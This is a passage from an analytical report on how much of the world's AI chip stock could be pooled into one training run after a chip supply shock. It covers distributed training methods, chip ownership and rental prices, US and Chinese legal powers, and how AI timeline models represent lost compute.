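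Microsoft's statements about the network's purpose are weaker evidence than a finished model would be. But the company has backed the idea with fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion, according to Dylan Patel in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

In all these cases one organisation coordinates distant pools of chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this distributed training, to distinguish it from projects without a single coordinator. A consolidated run after a supply shock would probably take the same form, though with less time to prepare. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses whenever they can get the power, because extra sites complicate a run and add points of failure, but a developer that can't buy new chips no longer has that choice.

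### Exchanging updates less often

Many chips sit in data centres without such fibre. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023 to make slower connections usable. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare where each copy started with where it ended up. If $\theta_{\text{start}}$ stands for the shared parameters at the beginning and $\theta_m$ for those of site $m$ at the end, the average change over $M$ sites is

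$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m)$$

The method treats this average as a single large gradient, uses it to update the shared model and sends the updated model back to every site.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. In the original experiments, the sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Eight equal sites would then be equivalent to about five without the loss. If the loss keeps growing at the same rate, 28 sites would be equivalent to about 15, and 10,000 small ones would need six times the compute of a centralised run to reach the same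 quality.

A newer version may lose less. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a system in which no site has to wait for the others. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Google DeepMind used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a comparison based on eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, against 198 for ordinary training, and its models averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent.

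The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports that the method matches the quality of ordinary training for conventional models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models. It also reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If that holds for much larger models, the 1.5-fold loss at eight sites is too pessimistic.

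These tests are tiny compared with the largest runs. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the paper's 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3×10^22 FLOP, about 17,000 times less than Grok 4. The largest completed runs over the public internet, by groups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research, were about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4. A developer who relied on DiLoCo for a record run would be using it at a far larger scale than anyone has reported. Ordinary data parallelism over dedicated fibre has already produced frontier models, so it is the safer choice for the largest sites. DiLoCo matters more for the chips that such fibre doesn't reach.

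### Mixed chips, memory and failures

The world's stock of AI chips includes several generations of Nvidia chips as well as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's processors. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the slowest at each step. Google DeepMind tested a method that avoids this wait by training a model on two generations of TPU at once. The slowest groups of chips lagged the fastest by 18 percent, and the researchers added a further 10 percent of artificial variation. The method kept the chips usefully busy 100 percent of the time, compared with the 84 percent that waiting would have allowed, and the model scored about as well.

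That experiment used a small model and chips from one company. Combining Nvidia chips with TPUs would be harder, because developers write much of their low-level code for one chip family and the two families may round numbers differently. With a DiLoCo-like method, the two groups of chips would only have to exchange parameters occasionally, so the problem looks solvable. Solving it would still take months of rewriting and testing, and a developer would probably stay with one family in the meantime.

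Memory sets a minimum size for each site. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameters, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 10^12 parameters needs 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s, before storing any intermediate results. A site needs thousands of chips to process its share of the data at a reasonable speed. Small server rooms could join only if each held part of the model, which requires much more frequent communication.

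Chips that serve customers are often the same types that developers use for training, but their servers may lack a fast network between them, which matters less when each server answers its own users. Such shortcomings do not always prevent training. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes pretraining a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public supercomputers in Europe. Engineers had considered this unfeasible because of the machines' design and network links, but adaptable software made it possible.

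Breakdowns become constant at this scale. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 1.2 million chips suffers a failure every 26 seconds. The DeepMind researchers simulated what that does to the share of time that the chips spend on useful work:

| Simulated chips | One tightly linked group, no adjustment | One group that carries on with fewer chips | 8 independent groups | 16 independent groups |
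|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The researchers chose a severe failure rate for the simulation, and the real experiments behind it ran on thousands of chips at most. The pattern is still plausible because a breakdown in one independent group doesn't stop the others. It suggests that a run across many loosely connected sites could waste less time than a run on a single tightly linked group of the same total size.

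A consolidated run could start before all its chips were available. In another DeepMind experiment, four groups of chips trained a model and twelve more joined for part of the time. Training took 38 percent less time than with the four groups alone, and the model's quality was the same. Conventional training with the same extra chips saved only 20 percent, partly because it had to stop and reorganise whenever chips joined or left.

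How soon a large run could start depends mostly on the fibre. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company built its AI network partly with new fibre and partly with cables it had bought years before. Owners with such cables could connect sites within months. New long-distance routes would probably take a year or more, because they need construction permits from several states and the switches at each end contain advanced chips that a supply shock might also make scarce.

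### Work that tolerates distance

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. Scattered chips can do most of this work. Each site needs a recent copy of the model and sends back mainly text, which uses very little bandwidth. The attempts can come from a version two to five updates old, so a site can keep working while it receives the next version.

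Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and drew on more than 800 scattered machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. If a frontier developer had the same ratio, only a fifth of its compute would need to be in closely connected data centres.

Generating attempts for reinforcement learning also suits chips that developers bought to serve customers, because it is nearly the same work as answering users. However, memory speed usually limits text generation more than arithmetic speed does, so the chips reach a smaller fraction of their peak rate. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning could therefore occupy a large share of the world's chips while performing fewer FLOP than the table at the start of this section implies.

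### Running longer on the same chips

A developer can also enlarge a run by using the same chips for longer. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions, and its central estimate is that the trend will reach that limit in 2029.

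The limit comes from progress elsewhere. A developer who starts a long run commits to today's chips and methods, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones and finish at the same time. Suppose that the run has to end on a fixed date and that the compute and methods available at the start improve at a continuous rate of $g$ a year. A run of $L$ years then achieves a result proportional to

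$$L \, e^{-gL}$$

which is highest when $L = 1/g$. If better methods triple the value of each operation every year, and the computing power available for a run grows 2.4-fold a year, the best length is about six months. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario also gives six months.

If a supply shock stops computing power from growing and methods still improve threefold a year, the best length for a run rises to 11 months. With sixfold improvement, it is less than seven months. The formula is too strict in that developers can update some of their methods during a run. Epoch AI accepts that runs might exceed a year if developers expect slower progress in chips and algorithms, and it considers a case with runs of three years.

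Training for longer multiplies the gain from joining chips together. Using ten times as many chips for four times as long would make a run forty times larger. But the model would arrive nine months later than after a 90-day run, and anyone forecasting when AI will reach a given capability would need to include that delay.

### How much of the stock could one run use?

The evidence supports only a rough range for the largest share of chips that could be joined in one training run if engineering were the only limit. The figures that follow are inferences, not published estimates, and they assume that every owner cooperates and that no law or contract prevents it.

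In the first six months, a developer could use only sites that already have good connections and compatible chips. Google is a useful test case because it designs its own chips and has trained models across sites for years. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepMind imply that Google as a whole had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, roughly 21 percent of the world's operating stock. If between a quarter and two thirds of those chips were suitable for a single run, that run could use 5 to 14 percent of the world's operating stock.

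With a year or more to lay fibre and adapt software, the run could include chips from several owners. Suppose that 60 to 80 percent of the stock is in sites large enough to be worth connecting, that one run could combine 50 to 70 percent of those chips despite their different designs, and that 80 to 90 percent of the remainder are free for the run after the developer sets some aside as spares and for testing. Then

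$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 24\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 50\%$$

The middle factor is the least certain, because nobody has reported a frontier run that combined chips from competing designers. A run that was mostly reinforcement learning could go above 50 percent, since the machines that generate attempts don't have to match.

For a run share of 1 percent, these figures give a headroom of 5 to 14 in the first six months and 24 to 50 after a year or more. If the sites had to rely on DiLoCo and the 1.5-fold loss at eight sites applied to frontier models, the useful gain from a headroom of 24 would be 16 or less. The ceiling could be much lower still if owners refused to give up their chips.

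## Who could take the chips, and at what cost?

With a year of preparation, it might be technically feasible for one training run to use a quarter to half of the world's AI chips, but only if the chips' owners cooperated. A company has to pay the owners to cooperate, while a government can also order them to.

### What each step of consolidation adds

The table compares pools of chips with the 160,000 H100e needed for a 90-day run the size of Grok 4's. It uses figures for the end of 2025, when about 16 million H100e were operating.

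| Chips gathered into one run | H100e | Multiple of the Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D compute | 0.9 million | 6 |
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million | 11 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together | 3.5 million | 22 |
| All of Google's operating chips | 4 million | 25 |
| The five best-resourced developers | 6.1 million | 38 |
| Half the world's operating stock | 8 million | 50 |
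| All operating chips in the United States | 11.5 million | 72 |

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had just under 4 million H100e, which would have allowed a run up to 25 times larger. Epoch AI's newer medians lower that multiple to 22. The May estimate of about 4 million for all of Google is somewhat higher than the 3.4 million implied by the later figures for DeepMind. The row for the United States assumes that the country's share of operating chips is the same as its share of the compute shipped since 2022, which is 72 percent.

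These pools have since grown. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, the company now has about 7 million H100e, or 44 times what the Grok 4-sized run needs. Half of a world stock of 42 million H100e would be 131 times what that run needs. But if the largest run has followed its historical trend and now needs 1.6 million H100e, the two pools are only 4 and 13 times that amount.

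### Who owns the stock

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, mostly from "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The breakdown below combines that estimate with figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and its earlier work on Meta.

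| Owner | Share of AI compute sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | about 25% |
| Meta | about 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 35% |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% |
| Everyone else, including xAI and smaller cloud companies | about 24% |

Governments own little of the world's AI computing capacity. The private sector's share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI, because companies added capacity faster than governments and universities did. A state that wanted a record training run would therefore need chips that others own.

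China's share of the compute depends on the measure. Chinese companies own about 5 percent, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share located in China at about 10 percent. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100e through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Measured by electricity use, China's share is about 11 percent because its chips need more power for the same work, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains. The same forecast puts Europe's share at about 5 percent.

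### Taking chips from customers

A developer's quickest way to get extra chips is to take them from serving its own customers. OpenAI could have roughly doubled its compute for research and training in 2025 by closing its products, but it would have cut off around a billion users and lost the income that helps pay for the chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and investors might not fund spending on that scale after a shock that had also hit the stock market.

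When Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026, it used the next chips it obtained mainly to serve customers. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage in the first quarter grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had to limit customers' use of its models. It then rented a large data centre from SpaceX, primarily to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. This is a reason to doubt that a developer short of compute would put its largest training run first, although Anthropic could still expect new chips to arrive later, which would not be true after a supply shock.

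### Renting: the case of Colossus 1

xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train Grok. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site to Anthropic. The site held more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, or roughly 300,000 H100e, and Anthropic was to have them within a month. One contract moved nearly enough chips for two runs the size of Grok 4's from one leading developer to another.

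The first published price for Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The deal covered about 325,000 processors at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, or roughly $5.30 per processor-hour. By October the companies had enlarged it to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity.

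SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out the chips at Colossus 1. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX's engineers had trouble connecting the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The network was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX kept training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to a passage of its stock market prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The chips that came onto the market were therefore the ones SpaceX found hardest to use for a large run, and a developer that relied on rentals after a shock might also be left with the chips that owners find hardest to use.

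The contract also shows how an owner can rent out chips without giving up control of them. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings with the US securities regulator, either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Elon Musk wrote of the original terms that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX told the regulator that it could use the capacity for its own models or easily find other customers, because frontier compute was scarce.

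If production stopped after those initial periods, SpaceX could give notice and have its chips back in three months. Anthropic would have time for one 90-day run if it started at once, but it couldn't count on having the chips for a second run.

### What scarcity does to prices

Rental prices for AI chips kept climbing after their 30 percent rise in early 2026. The H100's rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The newer H200 cost $4.56 and the B200 $6.75. The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chip models by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*.

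At $3.28 an hour, the chips for a 90-day run the size of Grok 4's would cost

$$160{,}000 \times 2{,}160 \text{ hours} \times \$3.28 \approx \$1.1 \text{ billion}$$

A run eleven times larger would cost about $12 billion, and one on half the operating stock of 2025 about $57 billion. If a halt in production tripled rents, these figures would rise to $37 billion and $170 billion. The leading developers could perhaps afford the $12 billion run, but the other three figures would strain or exceed their budgets. The calculation also assumes that one developer could rent millions of chips without raising the price, which it could not. Long-term contracts tie up much of the world's cloud capacity and leave little to rent by the hour, so the developer would have to pay existing customers to give up theirs.

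### Who would sell after a shock?

An owner who expects chips to become more valuable will ask more for them, but a buyer who shares that expectation and has a better use for the chips would still pay the higher price. An H100 rented out continuously at $3.28 an hour earns about $28,700 a year before running costs. At a discount rate of 10 percent, three years of that income is worth about $71,000 today, or $93,000 if the owner expects rents to rise by 30 percent a year.

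Chips are harder to buy when their owner wants them for another use. Google and Meta have their own frontier laboratories, and both use AI to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Cloud companies without a leading laboratory, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, have less reason to keep their chips, but they have already promised many of them to customers. SpaceX is in between. It now earns more than half its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

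A short lease suits an owner who expects prices to rise, because the owner keeps the chip and can charge more at the next renewal. I therefore expect renting to be much more common than buying. The main exception would be owners in financial trouble. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some companies have pledged their chips as security for loans or share ownership with outside investors. A recession could leave such companies unable to repay, and their lenders might then sell the chips to whoever still had cash.

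Companies could combine their chips by merging. If OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had merged by the end of 2025, they would have had 22 times as many chips as the Grok 4-sized run. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, and their suppliers include Google and Amazon, which develop their own models. Competition authorities can also take many months to review a merger of this size. Google alone could gather slightly more chips than those three companies combined if it stopped its other AI services and ended its cloud contracts. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

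At a rough guess, one company could gather about 1.3 million H100e by agreement, which is eight times the Grok 4-sized run and 8 percent of the world's operating stock. OpenAI would have reached that total at the end of 2025 if it had put half of its R&D compute and a quarter of its customer-serving compute into one run (about 660,000 H100e) and rented two sites the size of Colossus 1. To go much further, a company would have to persuade several large owners to give up their own plans.

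### What American law allows

The US government's main tool for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under its priority power, the government can require a company to fill certain orders before all others. Applied to a training run, this could work as follows:

1. The Defense Department signs a contract with a developer for the run and gives the contract a priority rating.
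2. The developer passes the rating on in its own orders to cloud companies.
3. Each cloud company generally has to accept the order if it can fill it, and has to serve it before unrated customers.
4. The cloud company charges its normal price. The Act protects it from damages claims by customers whose service it delays as a result.

The Defense Department routinely uses priority ratings, mostly for weapons and their parts. No court has decided whether the government could use them to take most of a cloud company's capacity for one AI model.

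The Act's allocation power is broader and lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. To control the civilian market for a material, the president must first find that it is scarce, that national defence depends on it, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt that market. Presidents have seldom used this power since the Korean War, though the government relied on it in 2020 to keep masks and other protective equipment in the country. A separate provision forbids hoarding materials the president has designated as scarce, which could matter if owners held chips idle while waiting for a better price.

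Neither power transfers ownership. The Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure within eight weeks. A similarly fast ruling on data centres would arrive before a 90-day training run finished.

The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, but someone who only had a contract to use that property may get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer who lost a profitable steel contract when the government requisitioned the mill's output. By analogy, a company that lost its rented chips to a federal project might have no claim, even though the chips' owner would be paid. At the September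 rental price, the government would pay $57 billion to use half the 2025 stock for 90 days. That is a small part of annual US military spending, so money would be much less of an obstacle for the government than for a company.

The government has used the Act on AI developers, though only to obtain information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use of Claude, but the department took other measures against the company. Neither case involved moving chips from one company to another.

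### What China could pool

China's government has broader formal powers. Its 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law allows it to requisition civilian property, with compensation for the owners, after it orders a mobilisation. State-owned telecommunications companies run many of the country's data centres, and a national programme called "East Data, West Computing" has been building and connecting computing hubs since 2022, so the government already influences where much of the new capacity goes.

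The number of chips in China limits what it could gain by pooling them. Smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies bought openly came to 1.7 to 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 11 to 12 times as many as the Grok 4-sized run would need. If China had pooled every AI chip in the country, it would have had about as much compute as OpenAI alone. The gain would still be large relative to China's own training runs if those have been smaller than Grok 4's.

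China would also start from smaller sites and a wider mix of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 H100e, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which is too little to repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, and they would probably lose access to much of it in a war.

### Would a state do it?

The argument that a state would consolidate its chips begins with rivalry. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, describe a belief among American officials that whoever develops the strongest AI first could gain a decisive advantage. They quote David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that neither the United States nor China can risk the other getting there first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,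 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer rivals' chips to the leading developer, whose share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 percent.

This argument would be stronger if a government expected its rival to finish a decisive model within a year, because that government would then have a reason to accept almost any commercial loss. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that China might move against Taiwan partly to stop the United States from gaining such a lead. If a war began for this reason, both governments would already care a great deal about the next training run, so consolidation would be more likely than after an earthquake or a war over Taiwan's political status.

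The chip halt itself would put less time pressure on Washington than it may seem to. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei kept producing while Taiwan's factories stood idle, China would need years to match the chips already installed in the United States.

Consolidation could also invite sabotage or attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would see an American Manhattan Project for AI and try to sabotage it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Data centres are hard to hide, and a run that depended on a few very large ones would give an enemy obvious targets in wartime.

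The armed forces would want the same chips. A government at war could use existing models immediately for intelligence analysis, cyber defence and logistics, whereas a larger training run would occupy the chips for months before producing anything. Hospitals, banks and software companies that had come to rely on AI would also ask for exemptions. Officials using priority orders would have to choose between training a new model and meeting these immediate needs, and I think they would usually favour the immediate needs in the first months of a war.

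A recession would make that choice harder. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Spending on AI infrastructure already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, and a government that diverted their chips would take away some of the income they need to pay for it. The government could compensate them for the lost rent, but other businesses would still lose the services they had bought.

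About 28 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States. American companies own part of it, and Washington could pressure them, but the host countries might refuse to let the chips serve an American project. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China's government may consider the excitement about artificial general intelligence overblown, since it appears to be concentrating on uses of AI in areas such as robotics. If so, it would be more likely to spread its chips across factories and the armed forces than to put them into one run.

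The United States has the legal means and the money to assemble a training run several times larger than any company could, but it would probably do so only during a war, and only if it was widely believed that one particular model would affect the outcome. Even then, it could use the priority power long before it settled the legal questions about seizure, and the first orders would probably go to a developer that already had most of the chips and staff needed.

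## Which quantity do existing timeline models reduce when chips are lost?

The best-known timeline models have no setting for a halt in chip production, so a user who wants to study a halt has to choose which number to lower. The options depend on whether the model tracks only the largest training run, tracks the chips of one leading company, or starts from the world's whole stock of chips. In models that track only the largest training run, a halt has no effect until the user changes a price or a budget.

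### Bio Anchors: money and prices

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, usually known as Bio Anchors, uses the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It then predicts when a developer could afford that much. Its median answer was 2050, according to the review of earlier forecasts by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The size of the largest run follows from two quantities:

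$$\text{FLOP of the largest run} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{FLOP per dollar}$$

Cotra assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of American GDP. Cotra also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. Under these assumptions, the largest run grows about 1.9-fold a year, far less than the fivefold annual growth since 2020.

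This equation has no term for the world's stock of chips, so a user can represent lost production only through its effect on prices. At the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, a dollar buys about 4.4×10^17 operations on an H100. If a halt in production tripled rents, a dollar would buy about 1.5×10^17, and the same budget would pay for a run a third as large.

Price is a poor substitute for quantity because, in the equation, a developer with enough money can buy any number of chips. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, which would rent 42 million H100e for 90 days at September prices. That equals the estimated world stock at the end of 2026. Bio Anchors projected that budgets would reach this 1% limit only much later, but a limit on spending does not work as a limit on the run share.

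### Davidson's model: world compute and a fraction of it

Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 adds the missing quantity. It calculates how much compute the world has and treats the largest training run as a fraction of it:

$$\text{largest run} = \text{world AI compute} \times \text{fraction used for the run}$$

The fraction can rise over time up to a ceiling, which is an input to the model and corresponds to the ceiling share.

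Davidson used the same brain-based method as Cotra to estimate how much training human-level AI needs, but also modeled the automation of AI research. Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more training an AI would need to do all of them than to do 20 percent of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, and better software makes each operation count for more. The model originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that newer data on compute and algorithms move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

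Both ways of modelling a supply shock fit easily into this structure. To lower world compute, a user removes the new chips and leaves the fraction on its planned path. To lower only the largest run, the user also lets the fraction rise faster, until it reaches the ceiling. The user would also have to delay the benefit of the model's hardware research until the factories reopened, because a better chip design is of no use while nobody can manufacture it.

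### GATE: one stock for the whole economy

Epoch AI's documentation describes the core of its economic model *GATE* (2025) as a loop in which investment pays for more compute, the compute trains and runs better AI, and the AI's work raises output and makes further investment possible. With its median settings, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034.

GATE has one stock of compute and no separate companies, and it calculates how to divide that stock between training new AI models and running existing ones. If a user stopped investment in new chips, GATE would therefore account for both the benefit of a larger training run and the output lost by running fewer AI workers. In the other timeline models, the user has to decide how far developers would shift chips towards training.

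Because GATE doesn't model individual companies, it is also a doubtful guide to consolidation. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others each train their own models, and the largest run uses perhaps 1 percent of the world's chips. GATE's training share corresponds to all of that training combined. The model therefore starts with much of the consolidation already done, and would probably understate how much larger a single run could become after a shock.

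GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make it disproportionately expensive to add compute quickly. These affect the recovery more than the halt. If half the world's chip factories were lost, rebuilding in the model would be gradual even if the returns were very high, because rushing would cost too much. A user could imitate a supply shock by raising the adjustment costs for a few years, which would leave existing chips running, as a real halt would.

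### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* of April 2025 gives the clearest account of how chip production turns into training runs. It accompanied *AI 2027*, the scenario in which the American president transfers rivals' chips to the leading developer. Dean expected the area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold. The world's stock would then grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production over that period, and silicon wafers to limit it later.

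The leading company's share of the stock also grows, by about 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute grows by

$$2.25 \times 1.5 \approx 3.4$$

times a year. Dean then multiplies the company's compute by the part of it used for training. The run share and the number of chips in the table follow from Dean's other figures.

| Model in the scenario | Training period | World stock, H100e | Leader's share | Part used for training | Run share | H100e in the run |
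|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 2.4% | 240,000 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 3.6% | 650,000 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 5.0% | 1.9 million |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 3.8% | 2.3 million |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 3.6% | 2.9 million |

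The run share falls after Agent-2 because the company moves its chips from training to research. By the end of 2027, it uses 35 percent of its compute for experiments, up from 6 percent in 2026.

Dean's forecast of the total chip stock at the end of 2025, 18 million H100e, was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. OpenAI then had 11 percent of the operating stock, close to the 9 percent that Dean forecast for the leader. The forecast of the largest training run was much less accurate, unless someone kept a very large run secret. It had Agent-1 using 4×10^27 FLOP by February 2026, eight times as much as Grok 4, which is still the largest known run. The main error was in the share of its compute that a company puts into one run, which is also the number that consolidation would change most easily.

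Dean expected factories to add 60 million H100e in 2027. To model a halt in production, a user sets that number to zero, and the stock stays at 40 million. The effect on Agent-4 then depends entirely on the two shares.

| Case | World stock, H100e | Leader's share | Part used for training | H100e for Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 2.9 million |
| Halt, both shares as forecast | 40 million | 18% | 20% | 1.4 million |
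| Halt, leader's share stays at 14% | 40 million | 14% | 20% | 1.1 million |
| Halt, leader's share stays at 14%, training part doubles | 40 million | 14% | 40% | 2.2 million |
| Halt, leader's share as forecast, training part doubles | 40 million | 18% | 40% | 2.9 million |

In the second case, a shock to the global chip stock halves the run. In the fourth, the company gets no chips from anyone else but can still do about three quarters of the planned run by taking chips from its experiments or customers. In the last case, returning to the 40 percent that Dean assumed for 2025 completely offsets the halt.

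Keeping the forecast's shares in the second case changes more than production, because it also assumes some consolidation. The leader's share rises from 14 to 18 percent of a stock that has stopped growing, so the leader has to take 1.6 million H100e from other users, equal to about five Colossus 1 sites.

### The AI Futures Model

The group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, replaced the scenario's forecasting method in December 2025 with a more elaborate one, the AI Futures Model. Its main measure of progress is effective compute, the amount of computation a developer would need to train an equally good model with present-day methods:

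$$E(t) = C_{\text{train}}(t) \times S(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is the compute available for training and $S$ is software efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. A global-stock shock and a largest-run shock both lower $C_{\text{train}}$, but they affect $S$ differently.

Software efficiency improves through research, and research also needs chips. In the December version, the company divides its compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and automated programmers. The speed at which it can carry out experiments is

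$$X = \left(\alpha \left(C_{\text{exp}}^{0.65}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(L^{0.5}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \approx -0.155$$

where $C_{\text{exp}}$ is experiment compute, $L$ is the programming work done by people and AI, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of each. The exponents below one mean that each addition helps less than the one before. Halving the experiment compute reduces the term $C_{\text{exp}}^{0.65}$ to 64 percent of its former value. The negative $\rho$ means that extra programmers can only partly replace missing chips. The model multiplies $X$ by "research taste", its term for skill at choosing which experiments to run, and the result determines how fast $S$ grows.

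A loss of chips therefore slows progress in two ways. It immediately makes the next training run smaller, and over the following months it slows software improvement because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. Software contributes more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence in most of the model's simulations, so the second effect may matter a great deal.

#### Where the model's compute figures come from

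These equations use the compute of the leading AI project. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast how this compute will grow and enter it as a series of numbers, one for each point in time. They mention that chip production, investment and energy could limit this growth, but the equations don't calculate the series from chip factories or the world's stock of AI chips.

When the AI Futures Project lowered its projections of the leader's compute and workforce, its median date for a superhuman programmer became about a year later. The date moved later by about another year when the new model included experiment compute.

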